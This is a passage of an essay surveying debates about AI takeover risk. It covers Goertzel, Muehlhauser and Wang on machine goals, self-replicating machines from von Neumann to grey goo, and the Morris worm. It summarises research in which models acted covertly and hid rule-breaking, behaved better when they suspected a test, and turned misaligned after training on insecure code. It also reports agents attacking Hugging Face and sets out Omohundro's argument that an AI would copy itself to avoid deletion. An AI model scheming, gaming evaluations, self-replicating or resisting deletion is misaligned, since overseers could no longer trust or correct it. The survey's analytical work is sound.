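Goertzel gave no probabilities, but made-up ones can illustrate the effect of his objections. If a hard takeoff has a 90% chance of happening and would then have a 90% chance of killing everyone, the risk from a takeoff is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, which counts as "highly likely". If the two figures are instead 30% and 40%, the risk is 12%. Somebody who believes the lower figures is right to reject the Scary Idea, but still thinks the project has about a one in eight chance of ending the human race. Goertzel correctly said that showing something scary is possible is very different from showing that it is likely, but a risk can fall well between the two, as the 12% risk does.

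He also listed Robin Hanson, Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom as knowledgeable people who knew the Institute's views but did not accept the Scary Idea. Bostrom turned out to be a poor example, because four years later he argued in *Superintelligence* that there were grounds to fear catastrophe as the default outcome.

### What LessWrong made of it

In *Ben Goertzel* (2010), a long LessWrong thread about the essay, one reader thought Goertzel had misunderstood the worry about values. The reader said the main worry was that human values are hard to get into a machine at all, and that most AGI programmers underestimate how complicated they are, rather than that roughly human values would drift. This seems right, since the history of human values is weak evidence about a machine's values when every society in it consisted of people with human brains.

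Another reader developed Goertzel's thought about empathy, arguing that a very intelligent machine would need empathy because if it wiped people out, it would lose all the benefits of cooperating with them. Somebody asked how much empathy he had for an *E. coli* bacterium. He said he had none, because he couldn't cooperate with it. This was more or less the questioner's point, since a very intelligent machine might have no empathy for people for the same reason.

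A defender of cooperation then appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. The reply was that the principle compares trading with somebody to ignoring them, and a powerful machine might have other options. Suppose the machine gains 10 units a year by trading with a town and nothing by leaving it alone. Trading is the better of those two options, but if the machine could gain 100 units a year by replacing the town with data centres, it would gain 90 more than by trading.

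Programmers expect bugs in any software they have not specifically tested, even accounting packages, and one reader saw no reason why the part of an AGI that stops it from killing everybody should be an exception. A sceptic replied that programs can already find and fix some bugs, and that people could let a machine improve in controlled stages. These measures would help with faults the machine can recognise, but if the mistake is in its goals, it has no reason to correct it.

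Goertzel's complaint that the argument was missing held up rather well. Readers asked for a single link to a well-structured case, and the closest anyone could offer was Yudkowsky's 44-page chapter from 2008. A reader who searched the chapter for the argument found it vague. Someone else posted a collection of links, but a critic who had read nearly all of them said they still weren't what he had asked for. Another participant found the complaint odd because Goertzel's reconstruction matched what he had been reading on the site all along, but if so, somebody at the Institute could have written the argument down.

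### Proof, and the case for going ahead

Goertzel also doubted that anybody could produce a provably safe AGI. A proof applies to a real machine only if its assumptions about the world hold, and physicists have revised their laws before. He added that no proof could rule out aliens who are waiting for humans to reach an IQ of 333 before eating them. A more practical problem is that even if someone could prove that a machine will always pursue a given goal, nobody knows how to define "safety" precisely enough to be that goal, because people understand their values largely through experience and empathy.

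*The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* mentions Goertzel's GOLEM design, which might keep its original goals while rewriting itself but would need far too much computing power to be practical. Goertzel suspected that any general intelligence able to run on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. Laurent Orseau told Kruel that a provably friendly AI is "a dead AI", just as a provably friendly human is a dead human. Orseau thought people might instead try to prove that unfriendly behaviour was very unlikely, but he was unsure whether even that was possible.

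These are good reasons not to insist on a proof, but they are not reassuring, because if every capable machine is somewhat unpredictable, its builder can't promise much about how it will behave.

Goertzel admitted that his own approach carried real risks. Nasty people might misuse early AGIs, or hurriedly build a superhuman one "that then does bad things of its own volition". He said this was different from the Scary Idea, and a LessWrong reader asked how. The question was fair, because much of what the Institute feared was a team rushing ahead without understanding its machine. Goertzel and the Institute differed mainly over how likely the danger was and whether careful builders would face it too.

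Goertzel still wanted to build AGI because he suspected that people could not cope with biotechnology, nanotechnology and other technologies without its help. AGI might also cure diseases, and he joked that anyone who prevented it on speculative grounds was killing his grandma. Suppose that other technologies carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, that AGI would reduce this to 5%, and that AGI itself carries a 12% risk. The chance of surviving both is then 0.95 × 0.88, or 83.6%, so building AGI lowers the total risk from 20% to 16.4%. If ten more years of safety research would halve AGI's risk to 6%, while the other technologies add a 2% risk during the wait, the total falls further, to about 12.5%. These numbers would support both Goertzel's case for building AGI and the Institute's case for not hurrying.

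One reader wrote that too little rigour ensures disaster, but too much causes delay, so somebody less careful finishes first.

### The dialogue with Muehlhauser

Luke Muehlhauser, who had joined the Institute in September 2011 and was now running it, took up the argument with Goertzel in writing the following January. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) opens with their agreement that AGI could be an existential risk or the best thing that ever happened to humanity, and that a good result would take careful effort.

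Goertzel then described a class he taught at Rutgers University in 2010, in which Anna Salamon of the Institute, a guest lecturer, told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random from all possible minds had effectively no chance of being Friendly. He objected that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build one with goals that looked friendly and an architecture roughly like a human's, and then raise it with care. According to Goertzel, Salamon then said only that the risk was at least not zero, and he had had almost the same conversation with several of her colleagues.

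The objection refutes the argument about random minds, but it does not show that Goertzel would succeed. A darts player doesn't throw at random either, but still usually misses the bullseye. The disagreement is about how small a share of possible minds would be friendly and how reliably builders can produce one of them. *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, a draft that a LessWrong member posted later that March, set out to answer Goertzel on this point.

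Goertzel asked the Institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. He said he would stop his work if somebody gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity. Muehlhauser more or less chose the last option. The most definite result of their dialogue was his public statement that the Scary Idea was a common view at the Institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He planned to write one for whatever he still believed after working through the details.

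In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) made much less progress on whether a superintelligence could have a stupid goal, such as rearranging every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. They discussed Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and goals can in principle vary independently. Goertzel said that what is possible in principle hardly matters. He proposed an "interdependency thesis" instead, that intelligence and goals are closely related in practice and a highly intelligent machine would tend to drift away from idiotic goals. He doubted, for example, that a superintelligence would keep caring only about the digits of pi. A reader pointed out that mathematicians happily spend their careers on pi, and that the work has involved new theorems, algorithms and specially built supercomputers.

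Goertzel also questioned Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. He said that many machines would pursue widely useful instrumental goals if something like natural selection produced them, but that this doesn't follow if engineers design them carefully. Muehlhauser answered, much as Omohundro had, that a superhuman machine would make plans and find its way around any rule that obstructed its goals. But Muehlhauser was assuming that the machine has fixed final goals and pursues them single-mindedly. Goertzel had already said that pursuing explicit goals takes so much computing that a real mind might do a great deal without consulting them. He added that Bostrom had claimed only that instrumental goals help with a "wide range" of final goals, not nearly all of them. Even if millions of possible designs would want to seize resources, engineers might not build any of them. Muehlhauser did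 not answer this objection and referred readers to Bostrom's paper.

Neither Goertzel nor the Institute had evidence about how goals change as machines become more capable, because no such machines existed. Goertzel admitted that his intuition that his project would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly was much stronger than anything he could prove. He thought the same was true of the Institute's intuition. He also noted that society often lets people start a project on a hunch, but requires an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria to stop someone else's.

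### Raising a machine

Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University in Philadelphia, had a more developed theory of where a machine's goals come from. Muehlhauser and Wang (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, debated it that April. Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. His argument went roughly as follows:

1. A machine starts with goals that its designers give it.
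2. It derives further goals from these, using its beliefs about the world.
3. Its beliefs come from experience, so two machines with the same design and different experiences will derive different goals.
4. The derived goals can conflict with the original ones and come to matter more.

The designers' choice of initial goals does not determine how the machine will behave. They could fix its experience, beliefs and resources as well, but then it would be an ordinary computer program that can't adapt. Wang concluded that a friendly AI would be mainly the result of "proper education, not proper design". Nobody can require parents to have only babies who will never become criminals. He did not think education could guarantee safety either, and he added that a machine with excellent goals might still do harm out of ignorance.

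Muehlhauser accepted that experience changes a machine's instrumental goals, but he expected an advanced machine to protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He said people could be pretty confident that a superintelligence would finish *Super Mario Bros* within 30 minutes if that were its only final goal. Wang did not believe that an adaptive mind separates its final goals from its instrumental goals in this way. Which view is right depends on how people design the machine.

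Wang also argued that people would learn how to educate machines mostly by interacting with "baby AGIs", much as parents learn from their children. He saw no reason to ask researchers to slow down in the meantime, and said that only more research on all related topics could make AGI safer. Muehlhauser asked whether he would say the same about making the H5N1 bird flu virus deadlier, but Wang did not address the comparison.

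Some readers found the analogy with children more alarming than comforting. One said that people are terrible at educating children, who routinely grow up to be awful. Another replied that on average they grow up to be average, and very few turn into Genghis Khan. A third asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. In the discussion of Goertzel's essay, someone else had argued that what you can teach a mind depends on the mind. Trainers spend years with tigers, and hungry tigers sometimes still bite off an arm. A child already wants affection and approval, but Wang himself said that an AGI's initial motivation would not necessarily be human.

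### Loosemore's shortcut

Richard Loosemore, a lecturer at Wells College in New York State, in some ways agreed with the Institute more than Goertzel or Wang did. He told Kruel that an AI with human-level ability would almost certainly become vastly superhuman unless its makers had used "dumb techniques", and that it was "absolutely essential" to make AI provably friendly first. But he also said this was not difficult at all. He thought the Institute found it impossible only because it was obsessed with the wrong kind of AI, and believed a safe AGI would need a design as close as possible to the human mind.

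When Kruel asked about the risk of extinction, Loosemore rejected the question because it assumed that somebody could build a machine intelligent enough to improve itself but with motives that nobody could prove safe. In his view, people who used designs with unstable motives would never get enough general intelligence from them to create a danger.

Loosemore assumed that whatever makes a machine's motives unstable will also cripple its thinking. This is partly true. A person whose aims changed every minute would never finish a degree, and a machine like that would not get far in redesigning itself. But a machine might have stable motives that are bad for people, or motives that hold steady for months and then change in an unfamiliar situation. Loosemore also treated "unstable" and "impossible to prove" as if they meant the same thing, but people have general intelligence even though nobody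 can prove what their motives are.

Loosemore would be proved wrong by a highly capable machine whose makers could not be sure of its motives, and by 2026 AI companies had come close to building one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were highly skilled, and OpenAI had not intended the attack. OpenAI also could not rely on GPT-6.1 Astra to stay within its limits. Loosemore could answer that these systems still lack the kind of general intelligence he meant. But he predicted that such designs would fail before they became dangerous, and a break-in at a company is already a danger, though a much smaller one than extinction.

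### Learning safety by building

Goertzel's alternative to a proof was to build artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers, and to study their ethics as well as their intelligence. People would develop a theory from the results and then decide together what to do next, such as building a superhuman AI, pausing, or creating an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. Like Wang's education of baby AGIs, this plan can work only if people survive the early machines' failures and the lessons still apply to stronger machines.

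So far people have survived the mistakes. The attack on Hugging Face shows that studying these systems can itself do harm, but it did not lead to a hard takeoff. METR's investigation produced the kind of evidence that neither Goertzel nor Muehlhauser had.

Research on training gives a more mixed picture. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes computer code with security holes and doesn't mention them. Although the examples were only about code, the model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice, when asked about other things. It did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer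 security class.

Wang could fairly say that this supports him, since the same initial model turned out differently after a different education. But it also suggests that educating a machine will not be straightforward, because the model learned something much broader than the lesson appeared to contain. The result also counts against Goertzel's view that human values are robust, at least inside a machine. But the researchers found the problem by training a model and looking at what happened, which is how Goertzel said people would learn.

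Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) reported a more encouraging result in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about principles against deceiving people before acting. They then put the models in situations that tempted them to act covertly, such as by breaking a rule and hiding it. One model, o3, acted covertly in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% afterwards. The training is surprisingly close to moral education as Wang described it, and it greatly improved the behaviour that the researchers could measure.

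The models sometimes realised they were being tested. The researchers found that a model behaved better when it believed this than when it didn't, and the training made such beliefs more common. Some of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may therefore come from models getting better at spotting tests, but the researchers could not say how much.

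## Why was self-replication singled out as the real danger?

Goertzel and Wang worried about what goals a machine would have and how people might teach it the right ones. Michael Dyer, the language-understanding researcher who expected "robot masters", was more worried about whether it could copy itself. He told Kruel that a robot that doesn't replicate is "probably not very dangerous", leaving aside robots for warfare. Brandon Rohrer, the engineer at Sandia, answered similarly when Kruel asked which threat of extinction worried him most. He named evolved variants of existing viruses and bacteria, which have no intelligence.

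People can in principle find and destroy a single machine, however clever it is, because it is in one place. But if a machine can copy itself, destroying 99% of the copies may only help temporarily, because the remaining 1% can replace them. By 2000, a theory and some alarming calculations already supported this idea.

### What a machine needs to copy itself

It isn't obvious that a machine can copy itself at all. A machine that builds things from plans would need a plan of itself. But if the plan is part of the machine, the plan must include a plan of the plan, and so on forever. The mathematician John von Neumann found a way around this problem in the late 1940s. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, set out his design, which has four parts:

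- a constructor, which builds whatever a description tells it to build
- a copier, which duplicates any description
- a controller, which runs the other two in the right order
- a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller.

The controller first starts the copier, which duplicates the description. It then starts the constructor, which follows the description and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the controller attaches the duplicate description to them, completing a second machine. The description never has to describe itself, because the copier duplicates its marks without interpreting them, just as a photocopier can duplicate a page in any language. Living cells do much the same with DNA, which they both copy and use as instructions.

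According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann called copying alone trivial because even crystals copy themselves without becoming more complex. He wanted to know how complicated a machine must be before its descendants can evolve. In his design, damage to a machine's arm need not affect its offspring, but they inherit any change to the machine's description and pass it on to their own offspring. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, concludes that such machines could evolve and become steadily more complex while also doing other work.

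This was a theory, and von Neumann never finished the detailed version, which describes a pattern on a grid of cells. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, credits a later researcher, Thatcher, with completing it. Von Neumann's machine also works in a stockroom that contains all the parts it needs. Much of the later argument was about what would happen to a self-copying machine outside the stockroom.

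### Drexler's sum

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined a self-replicating machine far smaller than a living cell. In the passage, which Freitas and Merkle quote at length, a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long follows instructions on a tape and builds things by placing atoms one at a time or in small groups. Tape fills most of the machine's interior, and Freitas and Merkle note that a separate device copies it, as von Neumann's scheme requires.

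Drexler estimated that the whole replicator would need fewer than 150 million atoms, and he assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms per second, it would take 1,000 seconds to build a copy, about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so one replicator working alone could make 36 copies. But the copies also make copies, so the population doubles 36 times:

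2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

That is about 69 billion machines by the end of the day's work. Drexler added that together they would weigh a ton in less than a day.

He imagined his replicator in a bottle of chemicals and said it could not replicate without materials, energy and instructions. His calculation holds only if these never run short, they reach every machine however crowded the bottle gets, the waste heat escapes, and no copy fails. If the atoms weigh about as much as carbon, the 69 billion replicators present after ten hours weigh only 1.4 milligrams. A bottle with a kilogram of usable chemicals would run out after about fifteen and a half hours. Exponential growth therefore has to stop, but a thousand times the supply would delay the end by less than three hours.

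In the frightening scenario, which people called "grey goo", replicators escape and use living things as raw material. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, examined it in an April 2000 paper, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. (Ecophagy means eating the environment, and biovorous machines feed on living things.) He listed several limits on how fast the goo could spread, including its method of copying, its travel speed, the supply of energy and chemical elements, the resistance of living things, and the heat it would give off. He thought the most important limit was people's determination and readiness to stop it.

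Freitas assumed that the replicators would need about 100 megajoules of energy to process each kilogram of material. Applied to Drexler's replicators, with the same assumption about their weight, his figure gives these rough results:

| Time since the first replicator | Doublings | Total weight | Power needed for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 1.4 milligrams | 0.14 watts |
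| 15.6 hours | 56 | 1.4 kilograms | 140 kilowatts |
| 18.3 hours | 66 | 1.5 tonnes | 150 megawatts |
| 21.1 hours | 76 | 1,500 tonnes | 150 gigawatts |

The last figure is the output of about 150 large nuclear reactors, concentrated in 1,500 tonnes of machinery. Long before that point, the replicators would run out of power or overheat, and their heat would be very hard to miss. Replicators that copied themselves more slowly would run cooler, but people would have more time to deal with them. This makes a sudden, unnoticed end of the world by goo much less plausible, as long as nobody finds a far more efficient design and somebody is watching for the heat.

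Freitas and Merkle report that Freitas thought effective defences were feasible but would take significant effort to develop. In a May 2000 mailing list post, *Freitas on Gray Goo*, the programmer Hal Finney had several concerns about Freitas's paper but thanked him for providing hard numbers in a debate that had too often been about generalities (Finney, 2000). Another participant answered, in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, that the paper could be true in every detail without showing that there was a safe path to nanotechnology. He expected people to use molecular machinery first for advanced fighter aircraft and mass-produced nuclear weapons, and thought they would have to survive those before worrying about gray goo.

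The computer scientist Nick Szabo doubted that a replicator could be both fast and independent. *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* points out that even bacteria rely on other organisms for food. It suggests that the simplest self-sufficient replicator might be the lichen, which grows slowly, and that the more a replicator has to do for itself, the slower it will probably be. Drexler's calculation has the replicator copying itself as fast as a well-fed bacterium, which is reasonable inside the bottle but much less so on bare rock. However, a replicator can do harm without being self-sufficient, as locusts do by eating what other organisms have made.

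### Joy's essay

Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000) described three threats: Drexler's replicators, genetically engineered organisms and intelligent robots. The Register (2000) reported that Joy's main concern was destructive self-replication, and that he considered these technologies more dangerous than the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction.

Something that replicates itself can keep spreading after it is released, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Destroying ten cities takes roughly ten bombs, each of which needs rare material and a large industry to process it, but starting an epidemic may take only one release of a germ. If each infected person infects two others, the total on paper passes the six billion people who were alive in 2000 after 32 rounds. Joy also warned that accidents and abuses of the new technologies would be "widely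 within the reach of individuals or small groups", according to a newspaper report reproduced by IATP, an American farm-policy institute.

Ease of production and self-replication don't always go together. Nerve gas is much easier to make than an atomic bomb but can't copy itself, and in 2000 nobody had any idea how to build Drexler's self-copying replicator. Joy's argument is strongest for engineered germs because natural germs already replicate outside the laboratory, and a malicious person would only have to modify them.

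John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied to Bill Joy within weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they complained that futurologists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. Joy had gone from computer simulations of tiny machines to machines out of control, and from molecules that copy themselves to a robot species. Brown and Duguid thought these were enormous steps, and that regulators, protesters and customers would intervene along the way.

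Brown and Duguid developed the argument the following year in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They recalled that nuclear experts in 1974 had predicted 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, when there turned out to be about 100. They also compared Joy with Thomas Malthus, the economist who warned that population grows geometrically while food production grows only arithmetically. On his figures, population would double eight times by 2000, making it 256 times larger, while food production would be only nine times larger. In fact, population grew about sixfold, partly because people in industrial cities had smaller families, and food production kept up. Malthus had wrongly assumed that nothing would interfere with the doubling.

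Brown and Duguid's main objection was that nothing replicates on its own. An organism needs a suitable environment, which people can often change, for example by washing their hands, tracking diseases or shutting down a laboratory. They quoted Ralph Merkle, a leading nanotechnology researcher, who said that artificial replicators work only "in carefully controlled artificial environments". They also argued that a virus that kills its host too quickly destroys its own means of reproduction.

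This seems right about machines that need a special supply of parts, but it's much less comforting about germs, because the human body is a suitable environment for them. A virus can spread for days before it makes anybody seriously ill, and somebody who designs one as a weapon may not care whether it survives in the long run. Brown and Duguid themselves described a seaweed that escaped through aquarium outlet pipes and was spreading across the sea floor off France and California. It threatened other seaweeds rather than people, but it found a suitable environment without anybody's help. The Covid-19 pandemic later gave both sides some support. People organised against the virus, as Brown and Duguid would have expected, and humanity was never close to extinction, but the virus still reached almost every country and killed millions of people.

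They were even more dismissive of Joy's claim that one intelligent robot was only a small step from a robot species. At a conference on humanoid robots at MIT in 2000, somebody had asked the experts to rate, on a scale from zero to five, the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings. Their collective answer was zero. It's striking that people who built robots were so unconcerned, but nobody in 2000 could have known enough to rule out something that might happen "eventually".

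### How much research should people give up?

Joy wanted researchers to give up some of these technologies, an approach he called "relinquishment". His argument had some influence. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, writes that Joy's essay introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of these groups, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

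Ray Kurzweil, whose optimism had first unsettled Joy, agreed with him about much of the danger. Kurzweil (2000) said in *Promise and Peril* that he often defended Joy against critics who thought self-replicating machines were impossible. He expected that routine laboratories would soon be able to make a germ more destructive than an atomic bomb, and that self-replicating nanomachines would take at least one more decade and probably more than two. But he thought that giving up a field as broad as nanotechnology would deprive sick people of treatments, and that the work would continue underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would do it.

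Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, thought nobody could make the judgments Joy wanted. The Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes him as saying that people can't even agree whether cars have been good on balance, so they can hardly decide in advance which inventions to forgo. He added that faster chips don't necessarily make machines smarter, let alone able to replicate. But deciding whether to allow a particular kind of replicator may be much easier than deciding whether cars were a mistake, because one can ask specifically what would happen if it escaped.

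Kurzweil favoured narrow prohibitions of this sort. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, proposed that researchers should not develop machines able to replicate in a natural environment. Kurzweil also liked Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which replicators receive their instructions from a secure central computer instead of carrying them. In von Neumann's terms, the machine contains the constructor but not the description, so copying stops when the broadcast does. Freitas and Merkle also describe a similar control on materials, the "vitamin architecture", in which a machine can't copy itself without an ingredient that its owners supply.

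These protections work well against accidents, but they do little to stop a builder who wants a runaway replicator and puts the instructions back in. Kurzweil also pointed out that the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology because living things carry their own instructions, so it doesn't help with the biological threat that he and Joy both expected to come first.

Freitas and Merkle also give a beneficial example of self-replicating technology, the Heifer Project, which provides farm animals to poor families. Much of the animals' value is that they breed. Self-replication alone therefore doesn't make something dangerous. Cattle reproduce slowly, need pasture and are easy to catch, while an engineered germ has none of these limits.

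### Factories that stay on the desk

In 2004 Drexler himself tried to end the talk of grey goo. He and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, and Drexler explained its message in a newspaper column, *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004). He wrote that manufacturing with molecular machines is simpler and more efficient without self-replicating systems, and that fear of runaway replicators had made rational public debate harder. Phoenix said that runaway replication could only come from a deliberate and difficult engineering project.

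The alternative to a replicator that lives in the wild was essentially a factory. Freitas and Merkle describe Drexler's design for a desktop machine that takes in small organic molecules, joins them into parts, and joins the parts into larger parts over ten stages. It makes a product weighing about a kilogram in about an hour. It needs no equipment for finding food or moving around, any more than a printer does. A wild replicator needs that equipment as well as everything the factory has, so an engineer who only wants to make useful things would be foolish to build one.

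I find this convincing about accidents, but it leaves most of the exponential growth in place. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* describes grey goo as unlikely but possible, and says that a tabletop factory could produce its own duplicate in an hour. If every new factory did the same, one factory would become nearly 17 million in 24 hours. People would have to supply the factories with chemicals and power and tell them what to make, so they could stop the growth whenever they liked, but a government in an arms race might not want to. Phoenix and Drexler thought that deliberate abuse deserved more attention than goo. The mailing-list participant who expected to face mass-produced nuclear weapons first had roughly the same worry.

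In 2008, *Wired* revisited Joy's essay and reported that the three technologies had not reached the level his scenario required. Kurzweil guessed that self-replicating nanomachines were probably more than two decades away, and he has been right so far, since nobody is known to have built Drexler's replicator.

### Dyer's robots

Dyer's answer to Kruel is the fullest statement by an AI researcher of the idea that replication is the real danger. He thought a robot that wanted to make many copies of itself could undergo fast "Lamarckian" evolution. Lamarck, a French naturalist, believed that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. This is mostly wrong for animals, and a blacksmith's children, for example, aren't born with his muscles. But a robot could write what it had learned into the plans for the next robot, so its descendants could improve much faster than animals do.

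Dyer used social insects to distinguish two ways in which robots could multiply. A queen bee lays eggs, which adds bees to the hive. Sometimes the hive also splits, and some of the bees leave to start another. Similarly, a factory can produce more robots, or robots can build another factory.

A factory that makes 1,000 robots a day makes 3.65 million in ten years, and the total grows linearly. If each factory also builds another factory every year, the number of factories grows exponentially, as Drexler's replicators do. After ten years there are 1,024 factories, which together make over a million robots a day.

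Dyer thought people could shut down a single robot factory as long as they controlled its energy and materials. He saw a more serious threat in robots clever enough to build a new factory and keep control of the resources it needed. He expected robots to follow their own goals in order to survive, especially in outer space, and thought these goals would eventually conflict with ours. He doubted that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, would help much, because they were too weak and robots that designed new versions of themselves would leave them out.

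His point about resources is a good one. A robot factory needs computer chips, motors, metals and electricity, which come from other factories with their own supply needs. To be independent, robots would have to copy a large part of the industrial economy. Szabo's point about bacteria applies here on a larger scale, and it suggests that people would have years to notice. But robots might find it easier to seize or buy supplies than to produce them. A factory's owners may also be reluctant to cut off its electricity if it is making them money.

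Self-replicating machines would not necessarily mutate and evolve. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology expected molecular manufacturing to fail in fewer than one operation in a quadrillion. At that rate, if a copy of Drexler's replicator takes a billion operations, fewer than one copy in a million would contain a mistake, and designers could add checks that reject faulty instructions. Dyer, however, was thinking of robots that change their designs on purpose, which error checking wouldn't prevent. Such redesign also doesn't require a large population, since one very capable robot could change just as much by repeatedly redesigning itself.

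Dyer's answer therefore only weakly supports the claim that the danger lies in copying rather than intelligence. His robots are dangerous because they are "smart enough" to build a factory, defend it and improve on their own design. A stupid robot that tried to copy itself would soon run out of parts. Elsewhere in the interview he said that humans are masters of the planet because they understand language so much better than machines do, and that machines would need this ability before they could dominate us. He mentioned that Watson, IBM's quiz program, couldn't read a child's story and answer questions about what the characters wanted. The chatbots of 2026 can do this easily, so at least one of the obstacles he saw is now much smaller.

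He thought most robots were harmless, but he was 100% sure that humans would lose their dominance because he expected people to build the dangerous kind eventually. He thought there was probably no way to travel faster than light, so journeys between the stars would take far too long for living creatures, and even a pleasant planet at the end would have germs their bodies weren't adapted to. Any civilisation that wanted to spread would have to send machines that could look after themselves. If a flying saucer ever landed on Earth, he thought there was a 99.99% chance that a synthetic being would step out.

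The part of Dyer's argument about space travel may well be right, but the argument doesn't justify 100%. A civilisation might never send anything to the stars, or it might send machines that can't reproduce. Even if it sends self-replicating machines, they might be trillions of kilometres away when they become powerful, and it isn't clear why they would then rule the people who stayed at home. The argument does show that the absence of replication is reassuring only while people have no strong reason to want machines that replicate.

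### Can AI change the physical world?

Pat Hayes ranked nanotechnology above AI as a risk for a related reason. When Kruel asked whether the risks from AI outweighed others, such as those of advanced nanotechnology, Hayes said no, because nanotechnology could make far-reaching changes to "the actual physical environment", while AI posed no such threat. He was most concerned about global warming over the next century. He didn't expect it to make humans extinct, but he thought our present civilisation might not survive.

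Hayes was comparing a technology for rearranging matter with the question-answering system he had described elsewhere in the interview, which has no means of acting in the world. On that comparison he is obviously right. But for decades the main thing missing from nanotechnology has been the knowledge of how to build it, and a sufficiently clever question-answering system might supply that knowledge. A LessWrong reader discussing the interview pointed out that you could ask the machine how to build nanotechnology.

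Another reader thought that a system only as good as a human expert would probably be safe, because human experts are. The reply was that human experts are dangerous, and that experts with no scruples would be far more dangerous if anybody could easily copy them.

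## Is software that copies itself the same danger?

Dyer's robots would have to build a factory before they could multiply, and Drexler's replicators need a design that nobody has. To copy itself, a program needs only another computer that can run it. The distinction between machines that replicate and machines that don't looks fairly clear for robots, but it is therefore much harder to draw for software. Twelve years before Joy's essay, people had already seen what a self-copying program could do.

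### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that broke into computers on the internet and copied itself from one to the next. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), the American government's review of the incident, dates the first reports to nine that evening. An hour later the program had reached many sites, and by early morning it had infected thousands of machines. The internet then had just over 60,000 computers, many at universities and research centres. Specialists call such a program a worm because it spreads on its own, whereas a virus in the strict sense needs a person to pass it on, usually unknowingly.

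The worm was not intelligent in any meaningful sense. It exploited known kinds of carelessness, such as weak passwords, and could not learn from its failures. Peter Yee, who was at Berkeley that night, recalls in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* that the worm kept reinfecting the same machines, which made them slower and slower. This slowdown was most of the damage. The worm did not delete files or reveal anybody's data.

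Nobody knows exactly how far the worm spread. The press reported 6,000 infected computers, apparently because somebody at MIT estimated that 10% of the machines there were infected and somebody else applied that percentage to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate, and put the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. The bottom of that range must be too low, because two government laboratories alone estimated their combined losses at $172,500, mostly in staff time.

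Many sites protected themselves by disconnecting from the network, though this also cut them off from messages about how to fix the problem. Programmers at Berkeley had posted fixes for the two main software flaws by late the next night, and most sites were rid of the worm by Friday evening, two days after it appeared.

So a stupid program can spread extremely fast, since going from one machine to 6,000 takes fewer than thirteen doublings. But the worm could infect only two makes of computer running a particular family of software, so most of the internet was immune, much as Brown and Duguid would have expected. Its copies also shared the same weaknesses, so the same repairs worked against all of them. Experts told GAO that a slightly improved version could have erased files or stayed hidden for weeks. Copying spread the worm, but its effect on each machine depended on the code Morris had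 written.

### Why a chess robot would copy itself

Morris designed his worm to spread, but Omohundro argued in 2008 that a goal-directed machine would try to spread even if nobody designed it to. Without special precautions, he wrote, even a chess-playing robot would try to break into other machines and copy itself. Copying, like staying switched on, would be an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps the machine achieve its main goal.

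Copies of the robot could play more chess, and if somebody deleted one, the others could carry on. Omohundro (2007) had already connected replication with self-preservation. He thought the benefit of playing more chess depended on how people formulated the goal, which seems right. Copies would help a lot if the robot's goal is for there to be as much good chess as possible, but very little if its goal is only to win its present game.

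The second benefit is more general, but it has limits. If three copies each have an independent 10% chance of being deleted this year, the chance of losing all three is only 0.1%. But the fates of copies of one program are rarely independent, as the worm showed. If there is also a 2% chance that a single software repair will remove every copy, the risk of losing them all is at least 2%, however many copies there are.

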